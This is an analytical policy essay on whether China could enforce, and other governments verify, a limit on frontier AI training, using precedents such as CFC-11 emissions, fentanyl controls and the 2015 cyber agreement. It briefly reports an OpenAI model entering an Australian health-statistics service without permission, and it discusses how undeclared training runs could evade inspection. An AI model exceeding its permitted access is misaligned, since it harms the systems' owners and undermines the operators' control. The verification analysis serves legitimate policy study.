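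The army has mostly obeyed when the leadership has directly ordered it to stop something. China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. Its weapons scientists had hurried through several tests in the previous year, but the army has carried out no full-scale nuclear explosions in the 30 years since the moratorium began. The United States has accused China of very small secret tests during that time, which China denies.

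The PLA's business interests took longer to remove. By the 1990s it ran thousands of companies, including hotels, airlines and nightclubs. In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, then president, ordered it to give them up, and it handed over most of them within months in return for a bigger budget. But units kept some paid work, such as letting buildings and treating civilian patients. In 2016 Xi's CMC ordered them to end that too, and gave them about three years. An AI training run is more like letting a building than testing a nuclear weapon, because it can be done quietly, while a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries.

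### What the purges show

Xi has punished senior officers on a larger scale than any Chinese leader since Mao. In 2023 he replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. The party expelled two former defence ministers in 2024 and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman and a family friend of Xi's, together with the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and one other active member on the commission, which had begun the term with seven members, including Xi.

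The purges suggest that no general could openly defy Xi over an AI limit and keep his job. They also suggest that Xi was badly informed, since he had promoted most of these men himself. From 2017 to 2022, Li Shangfu, one of the expelled ministers, ran the department that buys the army's weapons. In July 2023 that department asked the public for reports of corruption going back to October 2017. If bribery on that scale could go on for years in weapons purchasing, a military laboratory could probably buy chips without the CMC's auditors noticing.

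The campaign continues. The army sent lecturers to its units to explain a decision on stricter discipline adopted at a recent party meeting, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026) ("Transcript of the November 2026 press conference"). Frightened officers are likely to obey a clear order, but they are also less likely to report a subordinate who breaks it, because the report would invite questions about their own supervision.

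### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

Beijing has made one promise to Washington that directly restrained its own soldiers and spies. On 25 September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement still allowed spying for military or political purposes.

Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In a June 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*, the security firm FireEye examined 262 break-ins that it attributed to 72 groups of suspected Chinese hackers. It found that the number had dropped from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. FireEye attributed the decline to several earlier causes, including public exposure of the hackers, American criminal charges against five PLA officers in May 2014,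 and Xi's efforts to bring the army under tighter control. The threat of sanctions in the summer of 2015 probably also helped.

Xi reorganised the armed forces at the end of 2015 and put their scattered hacking units under a new command. He had his own reasons, since officers had reportedly been hacking companies for private clients. The agreement may therefore have worked because it required something he already wanted.

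The hacking later resumed under different control. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he thought there was less hacking than before 2015. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men whom they accused of working with the Tianjin office of the Ministry of State Security. The men had allegedly broken into companies that manage other companies' computer systems, and used that access to enter the networks of clients in at least a dozen countries. Beijing denied the allegations.

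Private contractors do a lot of this work. In 2024 someone leaked the internal files of i-Soon, a small hacking company. American prosecutors charged eight of its employees in March 2025 and alleged that it had worked for at least 43 state-security and police bureaus across China. They also alleged that it sometimes broke into a network on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy what it had found. It charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked.

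This is the most worrying of the precedents for an AI limit. Beijing could plausibly say that the army had cut back, while dozens of provincial bureaus bought similar work from little-known companies. How much of this the leadership approved is unclear. The trade war that began in 2018 had removed much of Beijing's reason to keep the promise, so the resurgence may reflect a change of policy more than a loss of control. A company like i-Soon could not afford frontier training, but it could afford to retrain a released model to attack computer networks. An AI limit that covered this kind of work would have to bind each of those bureaus.

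### Two understandings about human control

The two presidents are known to have agreed about military AI only in the Lima statement of 2024 and in the understanding that American officials described after the Shenzhen meeting. Only the Lima statement exists in matching Chinese and American texts.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nearly the same sentence in Chinese |
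| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | AI should always remain "under human control"; the military isn't mentioned |

The Lima statement sets a narrow but fairly clear limit that a computer may not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A computer may still analyse the radar data, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little else to rely on. The two leaders also promised to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but did not explain what that would rule out. They set up no way to check compliance, and neither country seems likely to accept one, since it would have to show a rival how it gives the order to fire.

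The Shenzhen understanding is broader and much vaguer. Bessent gave two versions of it in an interview reported by The Straits Times. In the first, humans must take part in any military decision. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander could launch 500 drones to search an area and destroy any vehicles they find, with the drones choosing the targets themselves. That would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation. Whether it satisfies the first depends on whether each attack counts as a separate decision.

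The presidents don't seem to have tried to settle such questions. When NBC asked Trump what the minimum limits he had discussed with Xi would be, he replied that they hadn't talked about definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, "Trump: Xi and I agree that some limits on AI are good"). According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

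China's own definitions are very permissive. In 2018 it told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started and that kill regardless of conditions or targets. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If Beijing interprets the Shenzhen understanding the same way, the PLA could keep every system it is known to be building.

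Beijing may not think it agreed to anything new. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), puts Xi's remark about human control in a sentence about AI's safety risks in general. According to Xinhua, he had used much the same wording at the White House in September. A week after the Shenzhen meeting, a journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary in light of it. Chen replied, without mentioning AI, that the two armed forces were in regular contact and should carry out what the presidents had agreed.

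Those at the Shenzhen talks were mostly economic and political officials. UDN's lists of who accompanied each president included no defence minister or serving officer. Their absence matters less than it would in most negotiations, because each president commands his country's armed forces and could give the order. But someone would still have to turn one sentence into instructions for drone units and missile brigades, and nobody who does that work seems to have taken part.

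The two armed forces talk to each other about subjects other than AI. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings, according to China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) ("Mid-November press briefing"). While the presidents were in Shenzhen, another group spent three days in Shanghai reviewing the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to UDN. Neither meeting's published summary mentions AI. The Shanghai talks are held under a 1998 agreement between the two defence ministries, and a similar group could work on definitions for AI if the presidents asked for one.

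China's officers might accept some limits on how they use AI more readily than outsiders expect. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 articles by Chinese officers and defence researchers for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and found widespread worry that AI systems were unreliable and could escalate a conflict. The party also has a political reason for caution. It has spent decades making sure that armed units obey its commissars, and it wouldn't want a machine making decisions that the commissars can't control. These are reasons to keep a human in command of weapons, but they give the army little reason to stop wanting stronger models.

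### The same gap in Washington

A Chinese negotiator could raise all these objections about the United States. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase at least as vague as anything in the Chinese readouts. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the directive's required reviews if the military need is urgent, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

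The American military also contracts with the laboratories that a pause would cover. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Congress passed a pause that exempted national security, any of these companies could in principle continue frontier development under a classified contract, as a Chinese laboratory could.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of AI. On 30 September 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to make more use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but neither had passed by late November.

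Each country's exemption makes the other's harder to give up. Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wrote after the September summit that neither side was willing to pause alone, partly because each feared losing the initiative in military AI. If Washington kept a classified exemption, the CMC could easily argue for keeping one too, and Xi would have to overrule his generals on the basis of an American promise that didn't cover the US military.

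## How another government could tell whether China was enforcing

If China promised to limit AI and one of its companies trained a forbidden model anyway, Washington would have to work out whether Beijing had cheated or had failed to control the company. Washington would need to penalize cheating, but if Beijing couldn't find the offenders itself, information might help more than threats. Outsiders have faced the same question over two earlier Chinese promises, one about a banned gas and the other about a drug. Keeping either promise depended on thousands of private chemical companies.

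### A banned gas on the wind

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The gas destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required every country to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been, which suggested that someone had started making it again.

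Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the new gas to eastern China in a 2019 paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used two stations that sample the air many times a day, one on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. After 2012, winds from eastern China brought higher spikes in the readings than before. They ran weather models backwards to find where the air had been, and estimated how much gas would have to enter it there to produce the spikes. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations couldn't detect emissions from most of western China or most of the rest of the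 world.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, had meanwhile asked Chinese foam makers which chemicals they used. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. One company said that local officials phoned before an inspection so that it could close for the day.

Beijing responded by inspecting foam companies nationwide and more closely supervising the plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. It reported finding only a tiny amount of illegal production compared with the thousands of tonnes in the air. But in 2020 a court in Zhejiang convicted a company that had bought about 850 tonnes of the gas between August 2017 and June 2019, continuing for a year after the scandal broke. The court sent the company's boss to prison for ten months.

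Air measurements then showed that production had mostly stopped. In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues, using the same two stations, put eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 tonnes a year below the 2014 to 2017 level. Foreign exposure may not have been the only reason. Emissions of related chemicals had started falling one to two years earlier, so some producers had probably stopped before Montzka published his findings.

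This looks much more like weak control than cheating. Beijing gained almost nothing from cheap foam, and it acted when foreigners showed it the problem. Outsiders could also check the result without anyone's permission, which they could not do for a drug.

### Fentanyl and the diplomatic calendar

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). At the time, China banned fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time, so a chemist could make a legal product by altering the molecule slightly. In May 2019, after Trump raised the matter with Xi, China banned the whole class, and direct shipments to the United States almost stopped.

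The trade shifted to precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Chinese companies sold them to Mexican gangs, which made the drug. Many precursors have legal uses in medicines, plastics or pesticides, and when one is banned, its seller can offer a close substitute. An American commission concluded in 2022 that China's chemical and drug industries had "outpaced the government's efforts to regulate them", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2024).

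That sounds like incapacity, but the timing of China's controls suggests that willingness mattered too.

| Date | Relations with Washington | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Suspended cooperation on drugs |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet near San Francisco | Restored cooperation |
| September 2024 | Regular talks on drugs | Controlled three fentanyl precursors that the UN had listed in March 2022 |
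| November 2025 | Trump and Xi have just met | Restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Added three more |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | Added others, with new sentencing guidelines shortly before the visit |

The pattern isn't perfect, since China also listed two precursors in July 2025, when American tariffs over fentanyl were still in force. But a ministry that can restrict a chemical in the month of a summit could probably have done so a year earlier. At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, the two governments again promised to cooperate more on drugs, and the same Chinese readout included a promise to cooperate more on AI, The Straits Times reported.

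Publishing a list of controlled chemicals doesn't stop anyone from selling them. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, suggested judging enforcement by refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions, closed companies and blocked payments. By that standard there is some evidence of enforcement. After American prosecutors indicted a company called Hubei Aoks in 2024, China's police told the prosecutors that they had made arrests and dissolved the company. Liu warned against generalising from the case. The State Department wrote in 2025 that China's enforcement was "uneven and opaque", and that China had often not acted against companies selling precursors that weren't on the list. The department has also said it has no evidence that Beijing directs the shipments.

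American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to about 37,000 in 2025. A group of drug-policy researchers argued in *Science* in January 2026 that a shortage of fentanyl had contributed, possibly because of Chinese controls on precursors. Liu called this plausible but unsettled, because treatment, overdose antidotes and changes among the Mexican gangs could explain much of the fall. John Wojcik of the investigations firm TRM Labs thought the traffickers' business model was basically unchanged, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Embajadas de EE. UU. y China en México cruzan mensajes* ("US and Chinese embassies in Mexico trade messages", 2026). Outsiders have no equivalent of the Jeju station for measuring precursor sales, so seven years after the ban they still disagree about how hard China is enforcing it.

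### What a tip reveals

Another government could learn more by giving Beijing a specific lead and seeing whether it acts. Suppose Washington thinks cheating and weak control are equally likely, and passes on the address of an illegal plant. It guesses that a government trying to enforce its promise would act within three months 80% of the time, while a cheating government might act 20% of the time, sacrificing a small company to look cooperative. If Beijing does nothing in that time, cheating becomes four times as likely as weak control, because a cheating government would fail to act 80% of the time and an enforcing one 20%. If Beijing ignores a second tip, and the two are independent, the odds rise to sixteen to one.

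These percentages are invented to illustrate why another government learns more by giving China the address of a suspected site than by making a vague accusation in a speech. Any government will deny a vague accusation, whether or not it is true, so a denial is weak evidence. The method can still mislead if the official who receives the tip never passes it up.

It also leaves out a government that could enforce a rule but doesn't much care to, which probably describes China's record on fentanyl better than cheating or incapacity. Such a government acts on tips when relations are good and loses interest when they aren't. Chinese commercial hacking seemed to follow a similar pattern, declining around the time of the 2015 cyber agreement and later returning. For an AI limit, this indifference could be as dangerous as cheating, because one unchecked laboratory might be enough to defeat the limit.

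### What inspectors could check in AI

A foreign government checking a limit on AI would need to find out whether China's known data centres were doing what their owners declared, and whether there were others that nobody had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to do this, three using equipment on or near the chips and three relying on people.

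| Method | What it can reveal | Ready now? | Needs Beijing's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Yes | No |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Yes | Yes |
| Visits to count chips | Whether declared chips are still in place | Yes | Yes |
| Records made by the chips | Which programs ran | No, too easy to tamper with | Yes |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether traffic fits the declared work | No | Yes |
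| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Whether the declared work accounts for the machines' time | No | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Undeclared projects, if people talk | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | The same | Yes | Not always |
| Spying | Potentially anything | Yes | No |

Inspectors would start with a list of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, because so few factories make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and leave cameras to show if anyone removed them. In China, the initial list would be missing many chips because so many were smuggled in.

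Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so inspectors would also have to check how the chips' time was used. A site with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example has 876 million chip-hours available in a year (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours). At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 69 million of them, or 8%. To show that too little time was left for a violation, the owner would have to show that at least 92% of the chip-hours went to permitted work. Inspectors could test the owner's account by rerunning samples of the declared jobs on a separate cluster that both governments trusted, but no such cluster exists.

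Limiting the cables between chips might be simpler. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip running a model for customers sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could keep serving customers but would be a poor place to train a large model. Inspectors would need to visit to check the wiring but wouldn't need to see any code.

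Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use, but their value is the hardest to predict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an American programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial crimes, and suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. This might persuade a Chinese engineer to come forward, but Beijing would be unlikely to welcome another government offering to reward its engineers for revealing secrets.

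A pause on research would depend heavily on such people. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of them. Nobody knows how to find every eight-chip machine in the world. The number of people who can advance the frontier is more manageable, probably in the tens of thousands, although that will matter less if AI systems take over the research.

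### When the ceiling stays still

As training methods improve, the ceiling would have to fall to keep ruling out stronger models, and inspectors would then have to find smaller violations. Suppose again that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A run that needs 40 megawatts today would need 10 after two years, about as much as the smallest site that satellites reliably find. At the 100,000-chip site, the owner would then have to account for 98% of the chips' time instead of 92%. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed international agreements that name a ceiling, and the ceilings ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run at the bottom of that range takes about 290 chips for 100 days and draws 0.4 megawatts, so the chips would fit easily in an ordinary office building.

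They also estimate that even sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out if their owners deliberately hide them. A 10^26 run already falls within that range. The satellite evidence behind the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### One suspected run

Suppose China has accepted a ceiling of 10^26 operations, and a company begins a forbidden 100-day training run in Inner Mongolia using 29,000 undeclared chips.

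On day 30 an American satellite photographs a large cooling plant running on a building missing from China's list. Infrared images show heat coming off it at the same rate day and night, which fits a training run but also a data centre with plenty of overnight work. By day 50 analysts have found the company advertising for engineers with experience of very large clusters. They also have an intercepted message that mentions the run, but using it would reveal to the company that its communications are being monitored. Officials argue about this for ten days, then send Beijing only the building's coordinates.

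Secrecy has already weakened the challenge, because Beijing gets an address with no explanation of why it matters. The challenge reaches the Chinese side of the AI dialogue on day 60. Someone there has to decide who should investigate, and no agency clearly has that job. If MIIT asked the province and the province asked the county, the company would describe the site as a cloud-computing centre, and officials would pass that answer back up. Beijing would then tell Washington in good faith that it had found nothing. Americans who had read the intercepted message would conclude that Beijing was lying.

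A team sent from Beijing would do much better, because it could read the meter, take the logs and question the engineers separately, probably within a week. But if the company showed the team a military contract, the team might have to leave, and Beijing would tell the other government that the site lay outside the agreement. That would be true whether the contract was for a frontier model or for something unrelated, such as naval weather forecasting.

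The training run would probably be over before the two governments finished acting on a tip about it. In early May 2026 American officials gave Chinese police information about two suspected drug traffickers, and the police arrested 21 people in mid-August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). That took about 100 days, even though the police already had a related case open. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reported that another American tip, from 2023, led to prison sentences for a father and son in Wuhan three years later.

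An AI agreement would therefore need a rule requiring the operator of a suspected site to switch it off before contesting the accusation. At two dollars an hour per chip, idling 29,000 chips for a week costs about $10 million, which the accusing government could repay if it was wrong. Each government would worry that the other might use false alarms to disrupt its companies. An annual quota on shutdown demands would help, much as New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

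Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal by Beijing to allow inspections as a violation in itself. That would discourage stalling, but refusing an inspection doesn't prove that a country is hiding what its accuser suspects. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, but the Americans found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

### Help or espionage

Beijing could learn from foreign checks, most clearly about the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese officials can't inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but Washington's rule of November 2026 makes exporters collect records on who uses such data centres. American officials could end up knowing more about a Chinese company's foreign training runs than the Chinese government does. They also have Nvidia's sales records and the evidence from smuggling prosecutions. If Beijing wanted to enforce a limit,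 it would have good reason to ask for all of this information.

Chinese police have accepted foreign leads on drug crimes. Wei Xiaojun, who runs the police ministry's narcotics bureau, said in June that China had investigated a number of cases using American leads, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026). The flow of leads also depends on Washington, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, partly to save money.

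Letting foreign inspectors into data centres is a much bigger step. An inspector who knows where the chips are could identify targets for sabotage or sanctions, and one who can read the logs might learn how a company trains its models. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security. An engineer who answered a foreign inspector's questions would need explicit legal protection, and might not trust it.

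China has previously let foreigners inspect sensitive company records when refusing would have cut its companies off from American investors. For more than a decade, it stopped American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would eventually have removed those companies from American exchanges if China kept blocking inspections. Beijing signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors spent that autumn reading the auditors' files in Hong Kong. In seven of the eight audits they examined, they found serious faults that Chinese regulators had missed or left uncorrected.

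The United States would struggle to find similar leverage over AI. It has already cut off China's access to many AI chips, and Chinese laboratories don't need a listing on an American stock exchange to train models. It could offer chips in return for inspections, but some American officials would see that as arming a rival.

Monitoring devices might make inspections easier to accept. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both countries would examine before installation and that would report only whether the rules had been kept, without revealing code or models. Developing these devices and testing them against determined cheats would take years. Until then, inspectors would mostly have to check sites in person. China has accepted hundreds of routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that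 the host can't refuse, and Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

### What would set off an alert

Incident notification needs much less access, but two days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the notification channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

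Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an Australian health-statistics service. A similar break-in at a Chinese ministry would require a call to Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, because OpenAI reported no evidence in the Australian case that the model had reached any patient's records.

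A low threshold would produce more calls, many about trivial events, but it would also give each side practice and catch the cases in which silence is most dangerous. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how either government would show that an intrusion by an AI agent wasn't a deliberate attack. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed is fairly good evidence that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. The same explanation is weaker evidence after the victim complains, because a guilty government would offer it too.

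A government can give other governments early warning only if it hears from the company first, so domestic reporting has to be compulsory. China already has part of such a system. Since November 2025, the CAC has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. But those rules mainly cover damage to an operator's own network. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, the laboratory's own network would be undamaged, and its managers could argue that they had nothing to report. The rules would have to cover harm that a company's AI does to others in any country, and companies would need a shorter deadline for reporting to Beijing than Beijing has for warning other governments.

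A record of such reports would also help outsiders judge Chinese enforcement. If victims in other countries kept finding intrusions by Chinese AI agents that Beijing hadn't mentioned, either companies weren't reporting them to Beijing or Beijing wasn't passing the reports on. To help find out which, another government could give Beijing the technical details of one case and see whether it punished the company for failing to report.

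### The same test for Washington

A Chinese official trying to judge American enforcement would have more to read, because American companies publish accounts, employees talk to reporters, and courts release documents. But the official would find few rules to check. Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies show new models to federal testers voluntarily. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported.

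If an American laboratory broke a voluntary promise, there would be little reason to ask whether the US government was cheating or unable to enforce the limit, since it would not have ordered the laboratory to do anything. Beijing might see little difference, because it would have limited its own companies in return for an American assurance that no American official had the power to enforce.

Incident reporting is slightly more developed. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It defines these incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Australian break-in might not have qualified. The reports go to California's emergency office, which doesn't conduct foreign policy.

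The US Congress could pass a binding limit, and federal agencies would probably be good at enforcing it. They have experienced inspectors, courts can compel evidence, and a company that broke the law would risk being reported by its own employees. But companies could sue, and a judge might suspend the limit for months while Chinese laboratories were still supposed to be obeying theirs.

American negotiators would also have trouble getting China to accept inspections. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. China could demand the same exception for its data centres.
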